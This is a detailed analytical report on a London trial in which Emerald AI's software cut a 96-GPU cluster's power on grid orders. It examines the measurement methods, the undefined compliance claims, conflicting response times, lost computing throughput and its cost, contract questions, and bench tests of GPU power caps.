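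Random sensor errors would largely cancel out across 96 GPUs, but if every sensor read 5% too low, the GPU total would be about 5 kW too low. Comparing the total with the rack meters should reveal the error. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's standard power reading is an average over one second. That is too coarse to study a single short computation but fine enough to time a 40-second response.

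The rack meters are much less suited to timing. The table below shows what a 20-second meter would record if the cluster's power fell steadily from 130 to 91 kW, assuming that the meter reports average power and starts its first interval when the order arrives.

| Interval after the order | Target reached in 40 s | Target reached in 45 s | Target reached in 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 s | 120.3 kW | 121.3 kW | 123.5 kW |
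| 20–40 s | 100.8 kW | 104.0 kW | 110.5 kW |
| 40–60 s | 91.0 kW | 91.5 kW | 97.5 kW |

This meter could distinguish a 40-second response from a 60-second one, but not reliably from a 45-second one, because the 40- and 45-second readings differ by at most about 3 kW, roughly the power of three busy GPUs. A small job ending at the right moment or a meter clock that was a few seconds off could produce the same difference. If the meter instead took a snapshot every 20 seconds, its readings would show only that the cluster reached its target sometime between two snapshots. A one-minute meter would be of little use, since its first reading would be 104 kW for the 40-second response and 106 kW for the 45-second one.

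The rack meters can confirm how deep a cut was and how long it lasted, but the exact response times depend on the GPU readings and Emerald AI's model. Emerald AI has not said whether it tested the model on meter readings excluded from its training data, and it gives no figure for the model's error.

### What "100% compliance" means

Emerald AI used the power readings to judge whether the cluster had met its targets. It reports 100% compliance, but neither London paper defines compliance. A definition would need a baseline, an averaging window and a tolerance band, but the partners have published none of these.

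The partners seem to have used the cluster's draw when the order arrived as the *baseline*, since Smith described each order as a change from its "current consumption". Because the jobs were random, the draw at that moment could be unusually high or low. If a 16-GPU job were saving a checkpoint, for example, a 30% cut would limit the cluster to 82 kW instead of 91 kW. In Phoenix, the utilities avoided this problem by using the average load.

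The averaging window determines how long a breach has to last before it counts. Suppose the limit is 91 kW and the cluster draws 88 kW for four minutes and 100 kW for one. Its five-minute average is 90.4 kW, so it complies, but per-second measurements would show it over the limit for a minute. Colangelo and colleagues used five-minute averages in at least one of their Phoenix plots.

The *tolerance band* sets how far the power may stray from the target. A 5% band around 91 kW would allow the cluster to draw up to 95.6 kW. During a simple cut, letting power fall below the limit does the grid no harm, but falling too far was an error in the football replay, where the cluster was supposed to mirror a demand curve.

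The partners must have allowed some leeway, at least in time. Taken literally, an order with no ramp time requires an instant drop in power, which the cluster could not deliver. It took up to 70 seconds to carry out one such order, yet the white paper counts the target as met. EPRI's *DCFlex Flex MOSAIC™ Framework* (2026), a two-page briefing on the scheme, also sets no limit on how inaccurate a response may be.

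The 100% figure is therefore Emerald AI's own judgement that the cluster stayed close enough to every target. That judgement may well be fair, but the standard behind it is unpublished, so nobody can compare the figure with another system's score.

### Cooling and the rest of the building

The measurements covered the computing equipment in the racks, but not the building's cooling plant, its lighting or the power lost between the grid connection and the racks. The white paper treats cooling as something to coordinate at larger sites.

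This boundary was still wider than the GPU-only one in Phoenix. If GPUs draw 100 kW of a 130 kW cluster's power and the other equipment's draw stays the same, a 25% cut in GPU power lowers the total by only 19%. A 30% cut was therefore considerably harder to achieve in London than it would have been in Phoenix.

A network company, however, cares about the power the whole site takes from the grid. Suppose cooling and losses add 26 kW to the computing load. A 39 kW cut in the racks is then 30% of the computing load but only 25% of the site's load, until the cooling slows down too. According to the white paper, the football test neutralised the extra load "on the local substation", but the partners report no measurements from a substation.

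### What an outsider would need to check the results

National Grid promised in March 2026 to share the performance data with industry, regulators and policymakers. The two London papers contain charts of selected tests, but not the data behind them. To repeat the analysis, an outsider would need:

- a log of all 22 orders as sent, with their times and the kilowatt targets that Conductor calculated from them;
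- the rule for compliance, including the baseline, averaging window, tolerance and any grace period;
- the GPU and rack-meter readings on a common clock, including periods without any order, to show how much the power varied by itself;
- the equation of the power model, and its error on readings that Emerald AI did not use to train it;
- a record of each job's GPUs, priority, start, end and checkpoints, along with every cap and pause that Conductor applied.

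The order log, the compliance rule and the rack-meter readings would be enough to check the longer events without relying on Emerald AI's model. Publishing them would not expose any customer's work, because the jobs were tests on public models.

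## How far and how fast the cluster's power fell

The largest power reduction in London was 40%, or about 52 kW, which the cluster reached in 60 to 80 seconds. The cluster also cut its power by 30%, or 39 kW, in 30 to 40 seconds, and held a 10% reduction, or 13 kW, for more than ten hours. The table lists the tests for which the partners have published details. Its kilowatt figures are based on the cluster's usual draw of 130 kW, but the actual draw when each order came varied with the jobs.

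| Test | Order | Cut | Power left | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football replay, half-time | 35% for 30 minutes | 45.5 kW | 84.5 kW | Held |
| Football replay, full-time | 25% for one hour | 32.5 kW | 97.5 kW | Held |
| Emergency replay | 30%, no notice | 39 kW | 91 kW | Reached within 40 seconds |
| Long reduction | 10% for over 10 hours | 13 kW | 117 kW | Held |
| Live event 1 | 30%, no notice or ramp time | 39 kW | 91 kW | Reached in 30–40 seconds |
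| Live event 2 | 40%, no notice or ramp time | 52 kW | 78 kW | Reached in 60–80 seconds |
| Live event 3 | 35% for 2–3 hours | 45.5 kW | 84.5 kW | Held |
| Live event 4 | 30% for 2–3 hours | 39 kW | 91 kW | Held |
| Carbon signal | New target every five minutes | Not stated | Not stated | Followed; emissions fell by more than 10% |

### The football replay

In their white paper, Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius write that electricity demand rose by nearly 1 GW after the penalty shootout between England and Germany at Euro 2020. That match had no shootout. England won 2–0, according to The Daily Brit's *England match sees electricity use jump 1400MW*. The white paper cites NESO, whose record shows rises of about 1 GW at half-time and about 1.6 GW after full-time. The only shootout on NESO's list ended the 1990 World Cup semi-final between England and Germany and caused a surge of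 2.8 GW, so the partners may have confused the two matches.

The mistake does not affect the cluster's power readings, but it makes it unclear that the replay covered two surges. Emerald AI's June 2026 slides describe both. The cluster cut its power by 35% for 30 minutes around half-time and by 25% for an hour at the end of the match.

The cluster made its deeper cut for the smaller surge, so the white paper's description of this response as "a perfect inverse mirror of the demand spike" can be true only of the timing. A proportional response with a 35% cut at half-time would have required a 56% cut at full-time, more than the cluster achieved in any test.

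The replay also provides little evidence of how fast the cluster can react, because the cluster seems to have followed a schedule. Half-time lasts 15 minutes, so a 30-minute cut around it probably began before the break. NVIDIA's blog post also describes the power falling as the simulated kettles "were about to be turned on". A schedule suits this type of event because NESO forecasts the surges and arranges extra generation in advance. With power cuts as deep as those tested, offsetting the real surges would have taken about 2.9 GW of similar computing at half-time and 6.4 GW at full-time.

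### The emergency cut

The emergency test measured reaction speed. In a replay of the sudden loss of generation in August 2019, National Grid and EPRI sent a surprise order for an immediate 30% power cut. According to the white paper, the cluster made the cut within 40 seconds. It shed an average of just under 1 kW per second, about the power one busy GPU uses.

Williams and colleagues give the same time but describe the cut as "approximately 30%". A 29% cut would have left the cluster about 1.3 kW above its 91 kW limit. The tolerance is unpublished, so it is unclear whether that would have counted as a success.

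The written result also doesn't give the rate at which power fell during the 40 seconds it took to reach the full 39 kW cut. The cluster could have shed most of that power in the first ten seconds, or hardly any in the first 20. The early drop would be far more useful to a grid that had just lost a power station.

According to the white paper, the cluster also cut its power by 40% in "roughly one minute" in a separate surprise test, an average of about 0.9 kW per second. This may be the same 40% cut that the partners report among the four live events below. If so, they have described only three fast, unannounced cuts, a small sample for judging typical speed.

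### Reductions lasting for hours

The grid partners also asked for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours, to imitate long periods of high demand or low wind. Among the reductions with a stated size, the longest was a 10% cut that lasted just over ten hours, and the deepest multi-hour cut was 35%, held for two to three hours. No source reports that the cluster held a 40% cut for ten hours.

The two tests withheld similar amounts of energy:

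- 10% for ten hours: 13 kW × 10 h = 130 kWh
- 35% for two to three hours: 45.5 kW × 2–3 h = 91–137 kWh

A 40% cut lasting ten hours would have withheld 520 kWh, about four times as much.

A 10% cut, or about 13 kW, is mild. At the power levels Kim and colleagues measured on the same type of GPU, Conductor could have achieved it by leaving 15 of the 96 GPUs idle. A 30% cut would have meant idling about 45 GPUs, and a 40% cut about 60, ignoring any savings in the rest of the equipment.

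Keeping power down during the ten-hour test was difficult because the jobs kept changing. When a single 16-GPU job saved a checkpoint, the cluster's power could fall by about 13 kW and then rise again, so Conductor had to offset swings as large as the cut itself. Williams and colleagues write that Conductor delayed flexible jobs until off-peak periods while critical jobs kept running. Much of the 130 kWh was therefore probably used later rather than saved.

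### Four live events in one day

National Grid and EPRI sent the four unannounced orders within ten hours according to both papers, or nine according to Emerald AI's slides. The slides give the size of each cut, which the papers' text omits. The two no-notice cuts came first, at 30% and 40%. The next two were 35% and 30%, and each lasted two to three hours.

The two longer orders alone thus covered four to six hours of the window. A chart in the white paper shows the power of individual jobs, which started and stopped throughout. According to the white paper, the cluster held the longer cuts "without deviation", which presumably means within the permitted tolerance, since no cluster running such jobs could keep its power perfectly level.

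This test came closest to real use, because a control-room operator might have to call on the same cluster several times in a day. EPRI concludes that a data centre can act as a continuously available grid resource, "at least for short periods of time". Conductor can put off flexible jobs for a few hours without much trouble, but if orders came every evening for a month, the postponed work could build up until customers needed it done, leaving less to postpone.

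### Following a carbon signal

In the fifth type of test, the power target changed every five minutes with the carbon intensity of Britain's electricity, meaning the carbon dioxide released for each kilowatt-hour generated. The cluster used less power when carbon intensity was high and more when it was low. The five-minute interval is better supported, since both papers and EPRI report it, but Emerald AI's slides list one minute.

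Speed was probably less of a challenge here, because even a 10% change over five minutes requires an average ramp of only 0.04 kW per second, less than a twentieth of the rate in the emergency test. But the cluster had to keep adjusting its power up and down while jobs started and finished.

EPRI reports that the cluster cut its associated emissions by more than 10% during the test, but does not say how it calculated this. The baseline matters because a cluster that does less work causes fewer emissions regardless of when it runs.

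EPRI's figure could include emissions that the cluster only postponed. If carbon intensity were 100 g per kWh in one hour and 200 g in the next, a cluster running at 130 kW throughout would cause 39 kg of emissions. Dropping to 91 kW in the second hour would cut that by 20%, to 31.2 kg, but the cluster would also use 15% less energy. If it later made up the missing 39 kWh at 100 g per kWh, total emissions would rise to 35.1 kg, and the real saving would be 10%.

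The cluster also had little room to raise its power above normal when electricity was clean, because the scheduler already kept the GPUs busy. During the periods of "increased utilization" that Williams and colleagues describe, power was probably returning towards normal.

### Why the published response times differ

The partners have published several different times for what seem to be the same fast cuts.

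| Source | Emergency replay, 30% | Live event, 30% | Live event, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White paper by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid, Nebius | Within 40 seconds | Under 30 seconds | Under 70 seconds |
| Press release by National Grid | Roughly 30 seconds | Not given | Not given |
| Technical paper by Williams and colleagues | Within 40 seconds | Under 40 seconds | 1 minute |
| Slides by Emerald AI | Not given | Under 40 seconds | Under 80 seconds |

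40 seconds is the better figure for the emergency test. It appears in both papers, and National Grid wrote "under 40 seconds" on a later web page about the trial. The "roughly 30 seconds" in the press release may come from the first live event, which was also a 30% cut.

For the live events, the times on the slides are exactly ten seconds longer than those in the white paper. Nebius's 20-second rack meters could explain this. A cut completed after nearly 30 seconds would first appear in the reading at 40 seconds, and one completed after nearly 70 seconds would first appear at 80. Emerald AI may have used its per-second GPU data for the white paper and the meter data for the slides. It may also have started timing at different moments, such as when the grid partner submitted the order or when the software received it. The technical paper's "1 minute" could be 70 seconds rounded down.

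The documents indicate that the cluster took 30 to 40 seconds to cut its power by 30% and 60 to 80 seconds to cut it by 40%. Some summaries pair the 40% cut with the speed of the 30% cut. NVIDIA's case study reports a cut of up to 40% "in under a minute", and EPRI's summary pairs 40% with "sub-minute response times". EPRI's European update goes further and reports cuts of 30–40% "within seconds".

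National Grid's headline claim that power fell by more than a third in under a minute is easier to reconcile with the detailed results. If power fell steadily by 40% over 70 seconds, it would have been down by a third after about 58 seconds. National Grid says on its web page that it saw a cut of this size and speed "in multiple tests", but does not identify them.

According to Adshead, Sivaram told a conference that after a signal in the middle of the night, the cluster cut its power by "over a third" within 30 seconds. Neither London paper reports a cut that deep in that time. The only cut they report as taking under 30 seconds was a response to an order to reduce power by 30%. The cluster's power may have fallen further than the order required, or Sivaram may have been speaking loosely.

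### Which controls could act within seconds

The partners have not published which controls Conductor used in each test, so what follows is inference from how the controls work.

Power caps probably accounted for most of the drop in the first few seconds, since they take effect almost at once. A 39 kW cut spread evenly over all 96 GPUs is about 400 W per GPU. Because Conductor spared high-priority jobs, the GPUs running flexible jobs would have needed larger cuts.

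Caps can act much faster than the London results suggest. In slides from August 2025, Emerald AI (2025) reported that Conductor had made a real computing cluster follow a signal that changed every four seconds. The signal came from PJM, the grid operator for part of the eastern United States, and was designed for fine adjustments to supply and demand. The 30 to 40 seconds in London may therefore reflect the rest of the process. The software had to receive the order from the web portal, choose the jobs, apply the caps, check its estimate of the racks' power and correct any shortfall. Conductor may also have lowered the caps in steps to avoid cutting too far.

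If Conductor could make flexible jobs start saving checkpoints immediately, pausing them would also have cut power within seconds, because a GPU's power falls while its job is still saving.

The 40% cut may have needed such pauses. By the white paper's times, the cluster shed 39 kW in about 30 seconds in one live event and 52 kW in about 70 seconds in the next. The extra 13 kW took another 40 seconds, or about 0.3 kW per second, a quarter of the earlier rate. Conductor may have reached the limit of what caps could save and had to start stopping jobs. But the jobs on the cluster had changed between the two events, and the second set may have been harder to slow.

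Delaying jobs that have not started is too slow for an emergency. If the cluster is running 12 jobs on eight GPUs each, and each job takes 20 minutes, one job ends every 100 seconds on average. Leaving its GPUs idle saves about 7 kW, so Conductor could expect to save less than 3 kW within 40 seconds. Within four minutes, however, two or three jobs would have ended, enough for a 10% cut.

Delays and pauses therefore make more sense as the main controls for reductions lasting hours, because they postpone whole jobs. Caps can then correct the small changes in power that remain. Caps also make more sense for the carbon test, because stopping and restarting jobs every five minutes would waste a lot of time saving and reloading them.

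### The return to full power

The reported 100% compliance covers ramp rates, so the cluster presumably respected any limits on how quickly it could return to normal power after a cut. But neither paper states how long it took to return or whether its power then rose above the starting level.

The published account of the Phoenix trial is clearer on this point. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* reports that the Phoenix cluster ramped down over 15 minutes, stayed 25% below normal power for three hours, and then ramped back up without exceeding its original baseline.

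A large rebound in power after each cut was unlikely in London because the GPUs were already busy beforehand. Even if all 96 had gone from their typical fine-tuning power to their rated maximum together, the cluster would have drawn only 6 to 15 kW more than usual, or about 4% to 12%. The postponed work would mostly have kept the cluster busy for longer.

Power could rebound much further in a data centre that normally leaves some GPUs idle, because delayed jobs could start on those GPUs just as the paused jobs resumed on the others.

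## Which jobs slowed down and what that cost in computing

When the cluster cut its power by 10% in the ten-hour test, its highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal throughput, according to the white paper by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius. To protect those jobs, Emerald Conductor capped, paused or delayed lower-priority ones, mostly fine-tuning. The partners have given no other figure for the trial's effects on computing, including how much work the lower-priority jobs lost.

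### What the partners reported for each priority

At 98.8%, the average high-priority job did about seven minutes less work than usual over the ten hours, which few users would notice. But this was the smallest power reduction whose size the partners have published, and it left the cluster with 90% of its power. An average can also hide uneven results. If one of eight equal jobs stopped for an hour and the others ran normally throughout the test, the average would be 98.75%. Neither paper gives the number of jobs in the average or how much their results varied.

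Both papers include a throughput chart for this test, and Emerald AI's June 2026 slides have one headed "Performance by Job Priority Group", so the company evidently measured more than the top-priority group. But the partners give no written figures for the lower-priority jobs, the cluster as a whole, or any job during the 40% cuts. The table shows what the two papers report about each test.

| Test | High-priority jobs | Lower-priority jobs |
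|---|---|---|
| Football replay, 35% and 25% | "Near-baseline throughput" | Some slowed briefly |
| Emergency replay, 30% | No statement | No statement |
| Surprise cut, 40% | Performance guarantees kept | No statement |
| Long reduction, 10% | 98.8% of normal throughput | Delayed until off-peak hours |
| Four live events, 30–40% | No statement | No statement |
| Carbon signal | No statement | No statement |

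National Grid's press release claims more broadly that critical workloads "continued to run as normal" during all the power reductions, which were as large as 40%, but it gives no throughput figures. NVIDIA is more careful in its blog post, which calls the protected jobs in the football test "simulated high-priority AI workloads".

When David Roberts of Volts asked whether the slowdowns really had no downside, Sivaram replied that Emerald AI had measured the effects in "meticulous detail" and cited London as an example. He also said there was "no such thing as a free lunch" and that some jobs would run more slowly or finish later.

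### Estimating what the other jobs lost

Over ten hours, 96 GPUs provide 960 GPU-hours of computing (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). The 10% cut in power reduced energy use by 130 kWh. If work falls in proportion to power, the cluster did roughly 96 GPU-hours less work than usual.

How much this slowed the flexible jobs depends on how many GPUs were running protected jobs, which the partners have not published. If half were, the 48 protected GPUs, at 98.8% of normal throughput, would lose about 6 of their 480 GPU-hours. The other 48 would lose the remaining 90 GPU-hours, so their jobs would average 81.2% of normal throughput.

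In general, let *r* be the power cut, *h* the share of GPUs running protected jobs and *q* the throughput those jobs keep. Then:

flexible jobs' throughput = (1 − *r* − *h* × *q*) / (1 − *h*)

The next table applies this formula to the London cuts. It assumes that protected jobs kept 98.8% during every cut, although the partners reported that figure only for the 10% cut.

| Power cut | Work withheld per hour | Flexible jobs' throughput, 25% of GPUs protected | 50% protected | 75% protected |
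|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6 GPU-hours | 87% | 81% | 64% |
| 25% | 24 GPU-hours | 67% | 51% | 4% |
| 30% | 28.8 GPU-hours | 60% | 41% | Not possible |
| 35% | 33.6 GPU-hours | 54% | 31% | Not possible |
| 40% | 38.4 GPU-hours | 47% | 21% | Not possible |

With half the GPUs protected, a 10% power reduction slows the flexible jobs by about a fifth, and a 40% reduction slows them by nearly four-fifths. The top tier's result could be the same in both cases, so its 98.8% figure is a poor measure of the total computing lost.

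Under the Phoenix limits, customers in the Flex 2 tier tolerate a 25% loss, so they would accept a job averaging 81%. At 21%, even a Flex 3 job could run for only about 3.8 hours in every six before losing more than half its work.

The assumption that work falls in proportion to power could be wrong in either direction. A shallow power cap usually costs less speed than power, so the true loss may be smaller. Pausing costs more, because an idle GPU still draws electricity. At the power levels Kim and colleagues measured, pausing a Blackwell Ultra GPU saves about 865 W. The proportional estimate credits each stopped GPU with 1,354 W, its share of the cluster's whole draw. For the ten-hour test, the range looks like this:

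| Assumption | Work withheld | Throughput of the unprotected half |
|---|---|---|
| Work falls half as fast as power | 48 GPU-hours | 91% |
| Work falls as fast as power | 96 GPU-hours | 81% |
| Conductor only pauses GPUs, saving 865 W each | 150 GPU-hours | 70% |

Because idle GPUs still draw power, a 40% cut also looks doubtful if half the cluster was protected. Pausing all 48 unprotected GPUs would save about 42 kW, but the cut required 52 kW. The other 10 kW of savings would have had to come from the processors, network and storage around the GPUs. Since the cluster did reach 40%, protected jobs probably occupied less than half of it at the time, or Conductor slowed some of them as well.

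### Postponed work and lost work

Starting a fine-tuning job six hours late doesn't hurt its user if they don't need the result until next week. The cluster still loses the GPU-hours it leaves unused, because they can't be stored. Whether the delay reduces the total work completed depends on whether GPUs are free to run the job later.

A cluster that normally has idle GPUs can use them to make up lost work. After losing 96 GPU-hours, a 96-GPU cluster needs ten hours at full load to recover if 10% of its GPUs are normally free, or twenty hours if 5% are.

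A cluster that is always full cannot catch up, because it can run a postponed job only by delaying another. It ends the month 96 GPU-hours behind, the equivalent of switching the whole cluster off for one hour. The owner could add GPUs, but those cost money and need power too.

The partners write that Conductor moved tasks to off-peak hours. Because the scheduler kept the London cluster full, those tasks must have taken computing time from other tasks. The supply of test jobs never ran out, so there was no fixed amount of work whose completion date could show how far the cluster had fallen behind.

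Commercial clusters may be nearly as full. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks GPU rental prices, compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. In a market this short of GPUs, a provider could sell every GPU-hour lost to a power reduction.

A data centre loses little computing over a year if it rarely has to reduce its power. Sivaram told Latitude Media that a data centre might have to do so for 50 to 200 hours a year. If computing fell in proportion to power, a 10% reduction for 50 hours would lose the London cluster 480 GPU-hours, or 0.06% of its annual capacity. A 40% reduction for 200 hours would lose it 7,680 GPU-hours, or 0.9%.

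### The price of the computing and of the electricity

As of late November 2026, Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* page lists the B300, the Blackwell Ultra GPU used in the trial, at $9.50 per GPU-hour on demand. A preemptible B300, which Nebius can take back when it needs the capacity, starts at $0.99. In May, Nebius charged $6.10 on demand and $3.40 for preemptible use in its UK region.

The 96 GPU-hours withheld in the ten-hour test would be worth $912 at the November on-demand price. That is 28 times the value of the 130 kWh of electricity, which would be worth $32.50 at an assumed price of $0.25 per kWh.

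In MCJ's podcast interview *Turning AI Data Centers Into Grid Allies with Emerald AI* (2026), Sivaram put the ratio even higher, saying that idling a GPU for an hour costs a hundred times as much as the power it saves. At $9.50 per GPU-hour, that would be right if electricity cost about 7 cents per kWh. He concluded that data centres today "don't care about the cost of power".

To break even, the operator would need a payment in addition to what it saves on electricity. The table shows how large that payment would be for the ten-hour test, assuming that work falls in proportion to power and that the operator could have sold every lost GPU-hour.

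| Price of a GPU-hour | Value of 96 GPU-hours | Payment needed per MWh not used |
|---|---|---|
| $9.50 (on demand, November) | $912 | $6,765 |
| $6.10 (on demand, UK, May) | $586 | $4,255 |
| $3.40 (preemptible, UK, May) | $326 | $2,261 |
| $0.99 (lowest preemptible, November) | $95 | $481 |

Sivaram told Volts that a new scheme in Texas would let a flexible data centre name the electricity price at which it would cut its use, and gave $2,000 per MWh as an example. At that price, the 130 kWh would be worth $260 to a site paying market prices, or about $2.70 for each lost GPU-hour. That would justify slowing cheap preemptible work, but not anything sold on demand.

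Slowing jobs that can wait for GPUs to become free is cheaper than using batteries or generators. On a full cluster, however, slowing on-demand work costs about $7 per kWh, so an operator with a generator would do better to start it first. Shayle Kann, who hosts the Latitude Media interview and whose investment firm led Emerald AI's $25 million funding round, ranks a data centre's options from cheapest to most expensive, as a grid does when it calls on power stations. He puts slowing jobs ahead of batteries and generators, provided that customers get the performance they were promised. Sivaram partly allows for the differences between jobs, since he expects some to rank above the battery and others below it.

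He also expects electricity to matter more as competition pushes the price of AI output down towards the cost of the electricity used to produce it. So far, Nebius's on-demand prices have risen instead, from $6.10 in May to $9.50 in November.

### What an earlier connection is worth

Kann and Sivaram agree that the main reward is a larger or earlier grid connection. The arithmetic supports them. If output falls in proportion to power, a full cluster loses one hour of output in each ten-hour cut of 10%. Connecting one day earlier gains 24 hours of output, enough to offset 24 such cuts. Cuts of 40% for 200 hours a year would lose 80 hours of full output, or a little over three days. The price of a GPU-hour does not affect this comparison because it applies equally to the output gained and the output lost.

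Sivaram's example is a 200 MW data centre whose supply rises to 230 MW one year ahead of schedule. He told Latitude Media that this would create "billions of dollars of value". At the London cluster's power per GPU, and ignoring cooling, the extra 30 MW would run about 22,000 B300s. Rented out around the clock at $9.50 per GPU-hour, they would bring in about $1.8 billion in that year. The owner would still have to pay for the chips out of that revenue, so "billions" seems high unless it includes the gain from replacing the site's older GPUs, which he also mentions. The trade is still a good one, because if the site had to give back the extra 30 MW for 200 hours, it would lose about 2% of the additional output, worth $42 million.

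A company that would otherwise have installed the GPUs at another site in the meantime gains only the difference in computing between the two sites, which might be small.

What a data centre gains from being flexible also depends on what its network company offers. Sivaram told Latitude Media that most American utilities still sell one level of service, and that a data centre generally cannot get connected sooner by agreeing to occasional power cuts. He named Google as an exception, which has contracts with several utilities for about a gigawatt of flexible capacity. A data centre that already has all the power it wants can earn only flexibility payments, which he described to Volts as "far less lucrative".

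### Who decides that a job can wait

In commercial use, Emerald AI's customers tag their own jobs by priority. In the London trial, the testers presumably chose the priorities. This matters for the 98.8% figure because top-priority jobs are easier to keep at full speed when there are fewer of them, and nobody in the trial had a deadline that would have given them a reason to dispute a job's priority.

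Real customers have a reason to call every job urgent unless they get something in return for labeling some flexible. Cloud companies already offer a discount for flexibility. Customers who rent a preemptible GPU accept that their job may be stopped, in exchange for a price that in November started at about a tenth of the on-demand rate. Nebius's preemptible prices can change every 15 minutes, so in principle a provider could raise them during a grid event and let customers decide whether their jobs were worth continuing. But the size of the power cut would then depend on how customers reacted, and Conductor has to hit a set target.

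AI companies have also begun to set prices by urgency. Sivaram pointed to Google, which in spring 2026 introduced separate prices for answers that developers need at once and answers that can wait.

Customers may not have to label their jobs, because NVIDIA says Emerald AI's software can also predict which ones are flexible. Software might recognise a fine-tuning job from its behaviour, but the job's power draw wouldn't reveal whether it is due tomorrow or next month. Automatic labels would therefore need some information about deadlines, or a way for the customer to overrule them.

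Customers can also limit what Conductor does with the labels. Sivaram told MCJ that some let the software schedule jobs and set GPU speeds directly, while others take only its forecasts and recommendations and make the changes themselves. The second arrangement seems ill-suited to a cut that has to happen within 40 seconds. Sivaram also said that Emerald AI cannot see what a customer's model is or does.

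### Who answers for a slowed job

An operator using Conductor promises the grid that it will cut power when asked, and promises its customers that certain jobs will keep running at speed. If too few flexible jobs are running when an order to cut power arrives, the operator has to break one of these promises. This happened in a mild form in London, when Conductor had to slow a high-priority job.

Contracts would determine who pays. Sivaram suggested to Volts that if a data centre failed to cut its power, it might pay a penalty, lose its connection after two or three failures, or have the utility open its circuit breaker. Those sanctions could easily cost more than compensating a customer, so an operator would probably put its commitment to the grid ahead of its commitments to customers.

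He was less specific when asked about a job that slowed down against the customer's wishes. He replied that preventing this was the reason to buy Conductor, but did not say whether Emerald AI would pay if the software failed.

Whether a slowed job met its SLA would often depend on the SLA's wording. A job that ran at 98.8% of normal speed for ten hours would violate an SLA that guaranteed 99% but meet one that guaranteed 98%. The partners have not published the thresholds they used in London.

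Ordinary cloud billing leaves much of the loss with the customer. Nebius charges for each second that a virtual machine runs, and its price documentation lists no discount for a slowed GPU. If a cap held a job to 81.2% of its normal speed, the customer would still pay $9.50 an hour, or $11.70 for the work normally done in an hour. If a job were paused but its machine stayed on, the customer would keep paying for a machine doing no work. If Nebius stopped the machine, the charge for computing would end and Nebius would lose the revenue instead. A contract for flexible computing would need different terms, such as charging for completed work or crediting the customer for each slowed hour.

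### Why a shared cloud has a harder task

A company that runs its own models in its own data centres can decide internally which jobs to slow down, because it knows which are urgent, bears the delay itself and benefits from the grid connection. Mytton's *If only data centers would participate in demand response* describes how Google has done this. When a grid operator warns of a shortage, Google's planning system calculates how far selected data centres should limit non-urgent tasks each hour, then reschedules those tasks or sends them to a site on another grid. Google used such methods in five European countries on winter evenings in 2022–23, and in Taiwan during the summers of 2022 and 2023.

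Mytton doubts that others can copy this, because Google had advance notice and complete control over its software and buildings. The operator of a shared cloud can't see its customers' work as clearly and has no right to rearrange it. He quotes a 2025 Duke University report warning that operators with many tenants would have to negotiate how to share the costs and rewards among them.

The slowdowns and the rewards fall on different people. Suppose a cloud provider gets a larger grid connection by promising to cut power, and fills the new capacity with new customers. The existing tenants' jobs then slow down several times a year, while the provider gets the extra income. Unless it shares some of that income with the tenants, they have no reason to label any jobs as flexible.

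Several companies may also stand between the grid and the user. Sivaram gave Latitude Media the example of a building run by Digital Realty and rented by a cloud company such as Nebius. The cloud company's customer might be a service that runs AI models for other businesses, which have users of their own. The company at the top of this chain can reliably promise to cut power only if each contract below it permits the slowdown, a problem Sivaram called "wickedly complicated."

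Emerald AI's solution is to supply software for every layer, including the utility, the building's operator, the cloud company and the end user. Sivaram believes the companies will cooperate once the grid offers faster connections in return. Going by the figures above, the incentive is large enough, but software can't determine how the companies divide it. The London trial did not test this either, since Nebius ran both the site and the cloud.

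Mytton and Sivaram largely agree that very large training runs should probably not be interrupted. Mytton argues that the risk may outweigh any benefit, because thousands of processors have to stay synchronised and the run may not resume cleanly. Sivaram told MCJ that the largest runs are so complex that "you probably neither want to pause nor shift" them. A data centre devoted to one such run would have little else to slow down, even under a generous contract.

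## What bench tests show about slowing and pausing GPUs

The London partners have not published how fast each job ran at each power level. Other researchers have measured how power caps affect speed by running the same job repeatedly under different caps. On NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, lowering the cap from 700 W to 500 W reduced job speed by up to about a sixth. Lowering it to 400 W reduced speed by 4% to 35%, and lowering it to 200 W reduced speed by 43% to 76%.

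### Speed at each power cap

Mayr, Wind and colleagues ran these tests at a publicly funded computing centre in Erlangen, Germany (*AI Application Benchmarking*, 2026). Each job used four GPUs in one server. The table shows each job's throughput as a share of its throughput at 700 W, the GPUs' rated maximum power.

| GPU and job | 600 W | 500 W | 400 W | 300 W | 200 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, training ResNet-50 (images) | 100% | 99% | 96% | 89% | 57% |
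| H100, training a Vision Transformer (images) | 97% | 92% | 85% | 70% | 38% |
| H100, inference with Llama 3 8B | 98% | 93% | 84% | 67% | 36% |
| H200, training ResNet-50 | 96% | 89% | 75% | 52% | 30% |
| H200, training a Vision Transformer | 92% | 84% | 72% | 48% | 24% |
| H200, inference with Llama 3 8B | 95% | 85% | 75% | 52% | 24% |

The bench tests also included pre-training Llama 3 8B, a model that the London cluster fine-tuned. At 400 W, the H100 kept 82% of its speed and the H200 kept 65%. At 200 W, the H100 kept 32% and the H200 kept 26%.

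Some of these caps probably saved little power, because not every job draws the full 700 W. ResNet-50 lost almost no performance on the H100 at caps as low as 500 W, probably because it drew little more than that without a cap.

The Phoenix trial produced similar curves on the older A100, which typically has a rated maximum of 400 W. Colangelo and colleagues found small losses at caps close to 400 W and steeper losses at lower caps. The number of GPUs in a job made little difference.

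There is less evidence on Blackwell chips. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured how much power a B300, the chip used in London, draws on different jobs. Some image-recognition jobs used 36–53% of its 1,100 W limit, while a large Vision Transformer used 95–97%. A 600 W cap would therefore save no power on those image-recognition jobs and more than 400 W per GPU on the Vision Transformer.

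### Why some jobs lose less speed than others

On the H100 and H200, a power cap slows the arithmetic units but leaves the memory running at full speed. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, showed this by running two extreme programs on 16 GPUs of each type. One multiplied large matrices, which is almost pure arithmetic. Between 500 and 700 W, each extra 100 W made it about 10% faster. The other mostly moved numbers in and out of memory. It ran at full speed on the H100 even at 200 W, and on the H200 it slowed only at 300 W and below.

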